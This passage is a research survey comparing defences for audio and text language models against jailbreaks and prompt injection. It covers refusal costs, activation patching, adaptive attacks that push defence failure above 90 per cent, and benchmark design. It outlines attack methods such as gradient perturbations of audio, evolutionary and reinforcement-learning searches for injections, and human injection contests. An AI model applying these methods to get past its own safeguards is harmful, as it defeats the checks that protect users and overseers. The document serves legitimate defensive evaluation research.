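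The relevant delay for the defender is the user's wait. The guard took 0.136 seconds per request, although Ranjan and colleagues had measured 0.045 to 0.060 seconds on an older graphics card. When the guard blocks a request, the user gets a refusal sooner because the model never runs. The defensive prompt adds no separate step and shortens the average refusal from 78 tokens to 52.

The published totals are less useful for comparing the defences because they include the time taken by the judge, which a deployed system wouldn't run, and each covers a different set of requests. Feng and colleagues measure answer time only on requests that all ten models answered. There were 23 of these without a defence, 14 with the guard and two with the prompt, so the prompt's apparent saving of 1.9 seconds per answer rests on only two requests. Timing the same requests under each defence would separate the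 effect of the defence from that of the requests.

### Three places to put a defence

Defences for audio language models can act on the input, on the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a request), or on its weights through training. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) divides them more coarsely into guardrails outside the model and changes inside it, and names excessive refusal as a central problem for the internal changes.

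Input defences include guards, defensive prompts and purification. Purification denoises the audio or adds random noise, as some defences for speech recognisers do. ALMGuard instead adds a sound pattern designed to trigger the model's own safety behaviour. These methods leave the model unchanged, but they can remove useful sound or miss an attack that sounds like ordinary speech.

Activation defences change a model's activations while it runs. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) runs harmful spoken requests through the model with and without a written refusal added to the prompt, and uses the average difference in activations as a direction associated with refusal. It removes the part of that direction that overlaps with the main patterns in harmless requests, then adds the rest to the activations for every request.

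Training defences change the model's weights so that it refuses harmful requests. They need data and computation in advance but can avoid extra computation at request time. RRS, for example, trains the model to represent requests in ways that help it refuse harmful ones without rejecting too many harmless ones.

In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) combine training with intervention during use. A small trained gate estimates risk from activations in the middle of the model. If the estimated risk is high enough, the gate switches on extra trained components in later layers, which push the model towards refusal. They compared AEGIS with six other defences on Qwen2-Audio. The first three columns of results give the percentage of unsafe answers on three sets of attacks, and the last gives the change in refusals of harmless requests, in percentage points.

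| Defence | Acts on | AJailBench | JALMBench subset | SACRED-Bench | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 12.55 | 16.70 | 42.45 | |
| Transcription by Whisper | Input | 12.15 | 31.09 | 3.17 | +1.4 |
| Defensive prompt | Input | 9.73 | 26.96 | 33.94 | +12.0 |
| ALMGuard | Input | 13.09 | 22.73 | 43.55 | +12.0 |
| SARSteer | Activations | 4.43 | 6.13 | 26.91 | +41.6 |
| RRS | Training | 11.61 | 26.32 | 38.71 | +11.3 |
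| OmniSteer | Training | 12.21 | 17.02 | 42.96 | +0.8 |
| AEGIS | Both | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | +5.3 |

Transcribing the speech first nearly eliminates unsafe answers on SACRED-Bench, which hides requests in conversations between several speakers, but almost doubles them on the JALMBench subset. Testing this defence on only one of the two sets would therefore be misleading.

AEGIS has the best safety results by far, and its gate limits the increase in refusals of harmless requests. These rose by 5.3 points with the gate, but by 21.9 points when Liao and colleagues left the added components on for every request. The table's test of AEGIS is fair in one respect, because they trained it without examples from the benchmark under test. Across six models, unsafe answers fell from 17.9 to 2.6 per cent with this training, and to 0.4 per cent when training included the benchmark. On Voxtral Small, however,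 13.2 per cent of answers on the JALMBench subset remained unsafe when training excluded JALMBench.

Text-only models face similar trade-offs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* that rule-based defences preserved task performance best. Very cautious defences in which a model reviews its own behaviour often led to more refusals of harmless requests, and methods using several rounds were the slowest.

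### Which harmless requests to count

SARSteer's 41.6-point increase in refusals contrasts sharply with its developers' results. Lin and colleagues built pairs of similar spoken requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to make a fake bank statement and how to obtain an official one. They score defences with the balanced refusal rate:

$$\text{balanced refusal rate} = \frac{1 + R_{\text{harmful}} - R_{\text{harmless}}}{2},$$

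where $R$ is the share of requests refused. Higher is better, unlike the benign refusal rate, although both teams abbreviate their measure to BRR. SARSteer raised Qwen2-Audio's score from 70.2 to 79.95 per cent, the best result among the defences they tested on these pairs.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Lin and colleagues derived their refusal direction using 100 pairs from the same collection as the 250 test pairs. Liao and colleagues derived that direction from their own training data and tested it on a spoken version of XSTest, whose safe prompts look harmful. The undefended model already refused 36.8 per cent of those prompts. Each team also had an interest in its own method, which performed better in that team's comparison. An independent test of both defences on both sets of harmless requests would help to resolve the conflict.

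Lin and colleagues also show how an easy set of harmless requests can hide the cost of a defence. They adapted FSD, a defensive prompt from work on images, and tested it on Qwen2-Audio. Refusals in per cent were:

| | No defence | FSD prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in the pairs | 62.0 | 90.0 |
| Harmless requests in the pairs | 21.6 | 63.6 |
| AIR-Bench, general audio questions | 1.2 | 2.6 |

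The prompt seems to have almost no downside on general questions. On the pairs, it raises refusals of harmless requests by 42 points but refusals of harmful ones by only 28. The level of these figures depends on how Lin and colleagues identify refusals. They search for phrases that include "avoid" and "It's important to note", a crude rule that can count a complete answer with a warning as a refusal.

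### SPIRIT, a defence by activation patching

*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) defends against a different attack, which uses projected gradient descent to add a faint perturbation to a recording until the model begins to comply. The attacker has full access to the model and takes up to 1,000 steps per recording. On 246 harmful requests in three synthetic voices, the attack succeeded 79.47 per cent of the time against Qwen2-Audio and 91.69 per cent against LLaMA-Omni.

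Djanibekov and colleagues report a success rate of zero for both models without the perturbation. In JALMBench, LLaMA-Omni gave harmful answers to 58.9 per cent of plain spoken requests. The studies used different requests, but their different scoring rules probably explain much of the gap. Djanibekov and colleagues count a success when the model gives the affirmative reply that the attack aims for, while JALMBench's judge rates how harmful the answer is.

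SPIRIT assumes that the attack works through a limited number of units (artificial neurons) that are unusually sensitive to the perturbation. It measures the sensitivity of unit $i$ as the average change in its activation $A_i$ over the $L$ positions in the input:

$$\Delta A_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\big|A_i(x_n+\delta_n)-A_i(x_n)\big|,$$

where $x$ is the clean input and $\delta$ the perturbation. SPIRIT ranks the units by this value and alters a chosen percentage from the top, in either the audio encoder or the language model. Activation patching replaces their activations with those from the clean recording. Two alternatives add 1 to the activations or set them to zero.

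A deployed system has no clean recording, so it would have to denoise the incoming audio and use the activations from the denoised version. Djanibekov and colleagues say their current implementation triples the compute needed for inference, not counting denoising.

They report results after defence only for Qwen2-Audio. In this table, the attack success rate is 100 per cent minus their defence success rate. The chat score runs from 1 to 10, and the WER is for transcribing clean audiobook speech.

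| Defence | Attack success (%) | Chat score | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 6.77 | 2.64 |
| Denoising alone | 0.8 | 6.28 | 3.40 |
| Patching, 10% of encoder units | 0.1 | 6.41 | 2.86 |
| Patching, 5% of language-model units | 3.7 | 6.80 | 3.15 |
| Patching, 20% of language-model units | 0.9 | 6.83 | 3.66 |
| Adding 1 to 0.1% of encoder units | 0.0 | 5.97 | 85.93 |

Patching the language model seems to stop nearly every attack without making conversation worse, though it increases transcription errors. But Djanibekov and colleagues measured safety and usefulness on different systems. They tested safety by patching with activations from the original clean recording, and usefulness by patching with activations from denoised audio, as a real system would. They explain that clean audio isolates the effect of patching from that of the denoiser. This is reasonable for studying the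 mechanism, but it doesn't show how well the deployable version resists attacks.

A defender who had the clean recording would not need patching, because they could give the model that recording instead of the attacked one. By the study's measure, the model never complied with a clean harmful request. Denoising alone needs no clean recording and allowed fewer successful attacks than patching the language model at either level in the table, but its chat score was lower.

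The safety score can count gibberish as safe, because the program that judges the answers looks for set phrases of agreement or refusal. In the last row, adding 1 to one in every thousand of the encoder's units gave a perfect safety score, but the model then got most words wrong. Djanibekov and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, so they report usefulness separately.

Djanibekov and colleagues tested the defence on recordings they had already optimised against undefended Qwen2-Audio. The attacker had full white-box access to the original model, but the attack was static because it was not optimised against the defence. They argue that resisting such a capable attacker implies resistance to weaker ones, but this would require the attacker to optimise against the defence as well. An adaptive attacker could do so by including the denoiser and the patching in the search for a perturbation that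 survives both.

The other defences were tested only partly, or not at all, against adaptive attacks. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test AEGIS against them, and the Taiwanese study used the same attacks on both defences. SARSteer's appendix includes tests that Lin and colleagues call adaptive, using audio versions of PAIR and GCG. Both are general-purpose attacks, so a stronger test would also redesign the attack around SARSteer's refusal direction.

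## Twelve language-model defences tested again with adapted attacks

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and five other organisations published a test of twelve defences for text models, using attacks adapted to each one. The speech defences AEGIS and SPIRIT lacked such a test. Most of the twelve defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

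### The defences and the attackers

Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues tested the other ten against prompt injections.

| Type | Defences | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Mark the trusted text, repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, or add an optimised safety prompt |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks |
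| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a hidden check that an injected instruction should disturb |

Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure to repeat the key as a sign of injection. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the model still tries to send the same email or delete the same file, the instruction probably came from the untrusted text.

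Nasr and colleagues picked the twelve defences to cover a wide range of techniques. They left out defences such as CaMeL, which make the model plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because most of the attacks in their test could not have changed a finished plan. Their results therefore don't show that every kind of defence fails. Nasr and colleagues argue that planning in advance suits only some tasks and makes a model noticeably less useful.

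All the attacks repeat the same loop, in which the attacker proposes some text, scores the result, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to propose more. Four families of search fit this description.

The gradient search was GCG, used only against RPO. In the reinforcement-learning search, an attacker model makes five attempts at an item in each session and receives the defended system's output and a score after each attempt. It runs 32 sessions per item, and training makes it more likely to repeat what scored well. The attacker model also receives the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence.

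The third family is an evolutionary search. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes eight new attempts based on a selection of earlier ones, and a second model rates each from 1 to 10. The ratings show which failed attempts came closest. With only a record of success or failure, the search would be little better than guessing. The search stops after 800 queries to the defended system.

People wrote the fourth family of attacks. More than 500 participants entered an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They wrote injections for AgentDojo, the benchmark for models that use tools, and could watch the model's actions after each submission. Nobody told them whether a defence was in place. A successful injection earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, so shorter injections scored higher.

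### Results by type of defence

This table covers the evolutionary search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with attack success rates in per cent. The fixed attack is a template supplied with AgentDojo. It never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so the table gives only the adapted result for that model. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed.

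| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adapted | GPT-5 Mini, adapted | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

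The training defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo, but the evolutionary search raised it to 96 per cent. Nasr and colleagues measured only 5 per cent when they ran the fixed template themselves, so a change of test set-up does not explain the rise. Reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against both Circuit Breakers and StruQ.

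Against RPO, reinforcement learning had an attack success rate of 98 per cent and the gradient search 96 per cent. For Data Sentinel, Nasr and colleagues measured how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's, and it scored over 80 per cent, about the same as an undefended model. On Llama 3.3 70B, the attack success rate against MELON was 76 per cent when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95 per cent when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

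Not every row shows the contrast between near-zero and 90 per cent. Spotlighting barely helped Gemini even against the fixed template, which succeeded 30 per cent of the time without Spotlighting and 28 per cent with it. Nasr and colleagues mention fixed-attack rates as low as 1 per cent for the prompting defences. That figure comes from running Spotlighting on top of MetaSecAlign, which already resisted the template, so Spotlighting contributed little to the low rate.

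GPT-5 Mini is an exception, since no adapted attack against it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate on this model from 75 to 47 per cent, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. They expect that several parallel searches per scenario would break GPT-5 Mini too. They did not test this, but it is plausible because they ran only one search per scenario and results varied a lot between runs.

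PIGuard offered the most protection on Gemini, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 74 to 39 per cent. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the protection would last if the detector were retuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms. Protect AI's detector deletes some of the secrets that attackers were supposed to steal, so they left those tasks out of its score. Its 81 per cent on GPT-5 Mini therefore comes from a different set of items and doesn't mean that the detector made attacks easier.

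### People against automated search

In 29 scenarios, contest participants and the evolutionary search attacked the same defended model. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. The participants did better as a group, but there were hundreds of them, and the search was a single run of a program. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

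The contest's success rates per submission are much less informative. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8 per cent of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place and 9.3 per cent without it. The scoring rules may explain this, because a participant who found a working injection had a reason to submit many shortened versions of it. A challenge where a few people did this would have a high success rate, even if the first working injection was hard to find.

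### Checking that the successes were real

An automated attacker will exploit flaws in the score it is given to optimise. Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ by trying to make the model output a set phrase. The attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, which made the model more likely to echo it. The high score didn't measure StruQ's robustness, because language models tend to copy repeated text anyway.

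Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand. In the contest, AgentDojo's automatic checker also made mistakes, and human judges ruled on appeals. Appeals would mainly recover successes the checker had missed, because participants have no reason to appeal against a success wrongly credited to them.

### Learning the attacks and choosing on the test

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) had already shown, using a then recent defence, how easily an evaluation without suitable attacks overstates robustness. A defence can look too strong because it has learned to block a fixed set of attacks, or because its developers chose its settings on the items they used to test it, and these faults need different remedies.

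The rise in MetaSecAlign's attack success rate from 2 to 96 per cent is what we would expect from a defence trained on a fixed set of attacks. It recognises those attacks and others like them, but the same malicious instruction gets through in a different form. Other defences have this problem too. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences against prompt injection, reports that defences which work on one benchmark often fail on others.

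Adding attacks from an automated attacker to the training data doesn't necessarily protect a model against attacks it wasn't trained on. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on fixed attacks and on others generated by reinforcement learning. The generated attacks clustered around two templates. The success rate of one family of attacks left out of the training rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent.

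The results are more mixed than He and colleagues' conclusion that the training failed to improve robustness to unfamiliar attacks. The average success rate across all five attack families left out of training fell from 33.3 to 19.6 per cent. The generated attacks clustered around two of those families, both templates, which may therefore account for much of the fall. An evolutionary search still succeeded 40 per cent of the time, down from 57.5 per cent before training.

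Choosing settings on the test items causes a different error. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings of a defence on the same benchmark and publishes the one with the lowest attack success rate. Even if all 20 are equally good, one of them will look best by luck. If the true rate is $p$, the test has $n$ items and the results for the $m$ settings are independent, the lowest observed rate is on average about

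$$p - c_m\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $c_m$ is how far the lowest of $m$ draws from a standard normal distribution falls below the mean on average. For 20 draws it is 1.87. With a true rate of 30 per cent and 100 items, the square root is 4.6 percentage points, so the published rate would be about 21 per cent. The developer would have gained nine points without improving anything.

In practice the results are not independent, because every setting faces the same 100 items. Some items are so hard to defend that they break under every setting and others never break, so neither kind helps one setting to beat another. Suppose 20 items always break, 60 never do, and the remaining 20 each break half the time, independently for each setting. The true rate is still 30 per cent, but only the last 20 items can vary by chance, and the best of 20 settings would now score about 26 per cent. If every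 item behaved the same way under all 20 settings, they would all score 30 per cent.

Sharing items reduces the extra error from picking the best setting, but the 30 per cent may still be inaccurate because the 100 items may be unusually easy or hard. A developer can remove the error from picking the best setting by choosing it on one set of items and reporting its result on another.

Exposing a defence that has learned the attacks takes new attacks, not just new items. If the developer wrote 100 new malicious instructions but wrapped them in the same templates, MetaSecAlign would probably still block nearly all of them. In these examples, learning the attacks also causes a much larger error than luck in choosing among 20 settings, which can't turn 96 per cent into 2 per cent.

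### A smaller gap in the 2026 comparison

In June 2026, He and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven of the same defences, using AgentDojo and two small models. They ran five families of fixed attack and six adaptive ones. For each defence, the table shows the highest success rate among the fixed attacks and the highest among the adaptive ones, in per cent.

| Defence | Qwen3-4B, fixed | Qwen3-4B, adaptive | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive |
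|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 45.7 | 52.5 | 19.3 | 20.0 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5 | 27.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| PromptGuard | 31.2 | 57.5 | 15.7 | 25.0 |
| PIGuard | 5.7 | 50.0 | 3.1 | 35.0 |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6 | 50.0 | 23.1 | 25.0 |
| MELON | 6.0 | 30.0 | 6.4 | 32.5 |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5 | 25.0 | 9.3 | 20.0 |
| Average of the seven | 21.7 | 41.8 | 12.4 | 23.9 |
| No defence | 46.2 | 57.5 | 30.5 | 35.0 |

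The average rises by 20.1 points on Qwen and 11.5 on Llama, far less than the rises of 90 points or more in the 2025 study. The rises are largest for the defences that did best under fixed attacks. PIGuard's rate goes from 5.7 to 50.0 per cent on Qwen, and on Llama its rate under adaptive attacks is the same as with no defence. Prompt Sandwiching's rate hardly changes on either model.

The studies differ partly because they use different baselines. Nasr et al. compare their results with the developers' own figures or a single template. He et al. use the most successful of five fixed attacks, which already gets past Spotlighting on Qwen nearly half the time. A stronger baseline leaves a smaller gap between the fixed and adaptive results.

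The adaptive attacks were also weaker. The best of them had a success rate of 57.5 per cent on undefended Qwen and 35 per cent on undefended Llama, whereas the 2025 search reached 75 to 100 per cent on its undefended models. Two of the six attacks were limited to 80 queries per case, the evolutionary search had 200 instead of 800, and nobody attacked by hand. Query limits are probably not the whole explanation, because Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The size of the attacker models may matter more, since several of the 2026 attacks used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

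The choice of test cases shows how weak the adaptive attacks were. Running every adaptive attack on all 420 cases would have taken too much computing, so He and colleagues chose 40 that at least one simple fixed attack had already broken on the undefended model. An attacker who tried those fixed attacks first would therefore have broken all 40 on that model, while the best adaptive attack on Llama broke 14. As with the 40-step attack on speech, a search with more information did worse than a simpler method available to the same attacker, so the adaptive figures are probably well below what a competent attacker could achieve.

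Other features of the comparison tend to widen the gap instead. The adaptive tests used 40 vulnerable cases and the fixed tests used all 420, so some of the rise may come from easier targets. Picking the most successful of six attacks on 40 cases also favours lucky results, just as picking the best of 20 settings does. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much of the gap comes from adaptation.

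He and colleagues also propose a defence, RETA, which trains the model to check each action against the user's request. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it in at most 7.5 per cent of cases on Qwen and 5 per cent on Llama. The Qwen figure is three cases out of 40, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 per cent, even for these attacks. Under adaptive attack on Qwen, RETA completed 55.8 per cent of users' tasks, compared with 69.2 per cent for MetaSecAlign.

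### How realistic an unlimited attacker is

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who has a lot of computing power and knows how the defence works. They say they want to find out whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. A company that runs an email assistant might reasonably care about the difficulty too. Its attackers may lose their accounts after a few suspicious messages, and they can't see a detector's confidence score, which Nasr and colleagues used in their search.

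The query counts weaken this objection. Across the models and defences, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110. These medians exclude the scenarios where the search failed, but they show that many of the breaks did not need vast resources. The contest participants also won without knowing which defence they faced.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a more limited attacker, who doesn't know which defence is running and learns only how often an injection succeeds. A language model uses that success rate to infer the likely kind of defence and write a new injection. Each injection also has to work across several user requests, because a real attacker who plants text in a hotel review can't know what each user will ask. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0 per cent of the attacks adapted this way. That is much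 lower than its rates in the 2025 study, as expected from a weaker attacker, though the models and tasks also differ.

Some defences held up. Ma and colleagues' attacks on GPT-4o-mini made no progress against Progent, which restricts the actions the model may take. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds tried to extract secrets from nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before delivery and allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Checking for a known secret is a much narrower task than recognising every harmful answer or action, so this success may not carry over to attacks with other goals.

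### The cost of adapting, and what fixed tests still do

An adaptive test takes far more work than running a stored list of prompts, and its result depends on the skill of whoever runs it. *RAISED* (2026), for example, presents a defence for models that use tools and tests it with an automated attacker, but no attempt scored well enough for the attacker to learn anything. The paper does not count this as robustness and limits its claims to static attacks. Reporting the failed attack as a near-zero success rate would have repeated the mistake that the 2025 study exposed.

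Developers can also adapt an attack themselves, since they know their defence best. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) raised the average attack success rate against an older jailbreak defence from a reported zero to 46.2 per cent. They then attacked their own replacement, where the success rate was 7 per cent at 13 times the computation.

Nasr and colleagues state that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they followed each defence's original test and so used several benchmarks. They also used different attacks on different defences. MELON's 95 per cent and RPO's 98 per cent therefore do not show which of the two is better, and using the study to rank the twelve defences would misuse it.

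Ma and colleagues object that people helped to produce many of the 2025 attacks, so other laboratories can't reproduce them or run them at scale. They instead apply one automated procedure to ten defences and five models. Each defence then faces the same attack effort, but not necessarily an equally strong attack, because the search may suit some defences better than others. Developers could also tune their defences to the procedure. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating any automated attack as a target, and say that surviving one is necessary for robustness but does not prove it.

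Fixed tests are still useful for checking whether a new version of a model fails an attack that the old version blocked. Developers can rerun them with little effort after every change, whereas an adaptive search whose results vary between runs is poorly suited to this. Fixed tests can also show that a defence protects against people who copy attacks from the internet. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers as one part of a larger defence.

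### Repeated and adaptive attacks in developers' system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model and the tests it has undergone. System cards in 2026 reported both repeated attempts and automated attackers, though in different ways.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, gives success rates for prompt injections by setting and number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that in a restricted coding environment, every injection failed across 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 per cent without those safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. Reporting only the coding result, or only the first attempt, would have made the model look much safer.

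Such figures are easy to quote out of context. For the earlier Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 33.6 after ten and 63 after 100, and attributes them to a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives the same figures as results for coding.

Claude Opus 5 did much better in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives these results for indirect prompt injection, in per cent.

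| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9 |
| Muse Spark | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8 |

Single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, and at least one of fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time. The second figure would be about 3 per cent if the attempts were independent and the scenarios equally hard, which suggests that the scenarios vary in difficulty, as JALMBench's requests do. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent.

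Trying fifteen prompts from a stored list measures how well repeated attempts work, but it measures adaptation only if the attacker optimised the prompts against the model under test or changed each one in response to earlier failures.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* describes a model trained to find weaknesses in other models, after the usual robustness tests had become too easy for the company's latest ones. Earlier models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red's prompt injections, and OpenAI says that training GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red made it much more robust. In the table above, however, GPT-5.6 Sol does almost exactly as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The tests differ, so both findings can be true. The training may protect mainly against the kinds of attack GPT-Red produces, as happened on a smaller scale when He and colleagues trained Qwen on generated attacks.

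OpenAI checked that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, still blocked jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. In a separate account of the model's development, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of progress on those tests. How well the result predicts resistance to new attacks depends on whether OpenAI's attackers searched for weaknesses in Astra itself or reused prompts that had worked on older models.

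Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 shows why it is useful to repeat tests across model versions. Anthropic found the model more robust to misuse overall than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts and to prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. In cybersecurity coding tests, it refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more harmless ones.

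## What the cases share and what a joint benchmark would need

A benchmark for text classifiers, speech recognisers and language models would need to combine tests that differ in almost every part. This table compares the seven cases, with MLCommons representing the jailbreak suites. *Audio Jailbreaks* is the National Taiwan University study of spoken requests.

| Case | Attacker's goal | Attack budget | Main scores | Validity check | Defences | Adaptive testing |
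|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Lin | Wrong label | Library defaults | Accuracy under attack, attack success rate | No human check described | Eight | None |
| Speech Robust Bench | Wrong transcript | SNR of 10 to 40 dB | Rise in WER | Loudness limit | None | None, but PGD rerun on each recogniser |
| Armory (speech) | Any error, or a chosen sentence | SNR of about 20 dB or more | WER, entailment | Loudness limit | MP3 compression | Unclear |
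| MLCommons | Harmful answer | Eleven attacks at fixed settings | Unsafe answers, Resilience Gap | Judge compared with human labels | None | None |
| JALMBench | Harmful answer to text or speech | 1 to 600 attempts | Attack success rate | People checked 180 verdicts | Five | Some attacks adapt to the model's answers |
| *Audio Jailbreaks* | Harmful answer to speech | 1 or 20 recordings | Attack success rate, benign refusal rate, delay | Judge's verdict | Two | None |
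| Nasr and colleagues | Harmful answer or injected action | Up to 800 queries in one search, plus human attackers | Attack success rate | People checked every success | Twelve | Attacks redesigned for each defence |

Only Nasr and colleagues redesigned their attacks for each defence, and they warn against comparing the results across defences. The other six cases use the same attacks on every system, which makes comparison easier but may leave the strongest attack untried. A joint benchmark needs both kinds of test and should report their results separately.

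JALMBench is the only case that gives a model the same request in text and in speech. A difference in score between any other two rows could come from the model, the task, the attack or the scoring rule.

### Common infrastructure and separate rules

Armory's configuration files show that one format can serve unrelated tasks. A joint benchmark could add a common interface that takes an item and returns the output, the running time and any scores the attacker is allowed to see. The interface should cover the whole defended system, including filters around the model, or the attack will test only part of the defence.

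Text and speech can also share a format for declaring the threat model. Jain and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal because the same method can appear in several kinds of input. But the goal alone doesn't make results comparable, because the attacker's access also varies. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues cover, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and four gray-box, and nine use a mixture. The declaration should therefore also state the attacker's access, permitted changes, number of attempts and computing time, each with its unit.

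Researchers can log the same information for every test: all attempts, including failures, the random seeds, the exact input after any template or audio processing, and the judge's verdict. Others could then recount the successes under a different rule without repeating the attack.

Version numbers for the data, attack code and judge are just as important. RobustBench's maintainers removed an unnecessary resizing step from one of their image tests in May 2022, and the top two entries changed places, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Without a version number, a reader might have thought that one of the models had improved.

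The text and speech evaluations can also use the same statistical methods, provided that the original item is the unit of analysis, because twenty recordings of one request are not independent.

Perturbation limits, success rules and human checks have to remain specific to each task. A reader can judge whether an edited review still deserves its label, a listener whether a recording still contains the same words, and an expert whether an answer breaks a policy. Agreement on one of these questions is not evidence about the others.

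*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies one scoring scheme to attacks on language models, image classifiers and models that combine text with images. The scheme covers attack success rate, transfer to other models, number of queries, perplexity and the ability to evade defences. The number of queries means roughly the same thing in each case, but perplexity measures how improbable a text is and has no direct equivalent for changes to pixels or sound. Alotaibi and Ahmed take their figures from the original papers, so scores under the same heading may come from different judges and settings.

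### RobustBench as a precedent

RobustBench addresses a simpler version of this problem for image classifiers. Its standard test, AutoAttack, runs three white-box attacks and then Square Attack, a black-box method. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. The attacks need no tuning, and the maintainers run them independently of the model's developers. When they repeated the test on four models with four random seeds each, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was below 0.02 percentage points.

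This reliability depends partly on what RobustBench excludes. *RobustBench* rules out classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, that behave randomly, or that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Such designs often stop standard attacks without making the model much more robust. The maintainers accept that these limits could discourage useful research, and say they will relax them if reliable standard tests appear.

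AutoAttack also warns the tester when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks. Square Attack is a black-box attack, so it has less information about the model, and its success suggests that the white-box attacks failed to use the extra information they had. The maintainers added the warning because of one defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4 per cent. AutoAttack had lowered this to 18.50 per cent, and they noticed that Square Attack had pushed accuracy well below the level left by the white-box attacks. When they ran it from 30 starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40 per cent.

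Adaptive tests have changed the ranking as well. In April 2026, the highest standard score on the main RobustBench leaderboard was 75.28 per cent, for a model with an added component called MeanSparse. An attack adapted to that component lowered the score to 73.10, which put the model second, behind one with 73.71. The automatic warning had not marked the MeanSparse result as unreliable. Another model fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent when testers used attacks built on the model it was derived from, which put it sixteenth instead of fifth.

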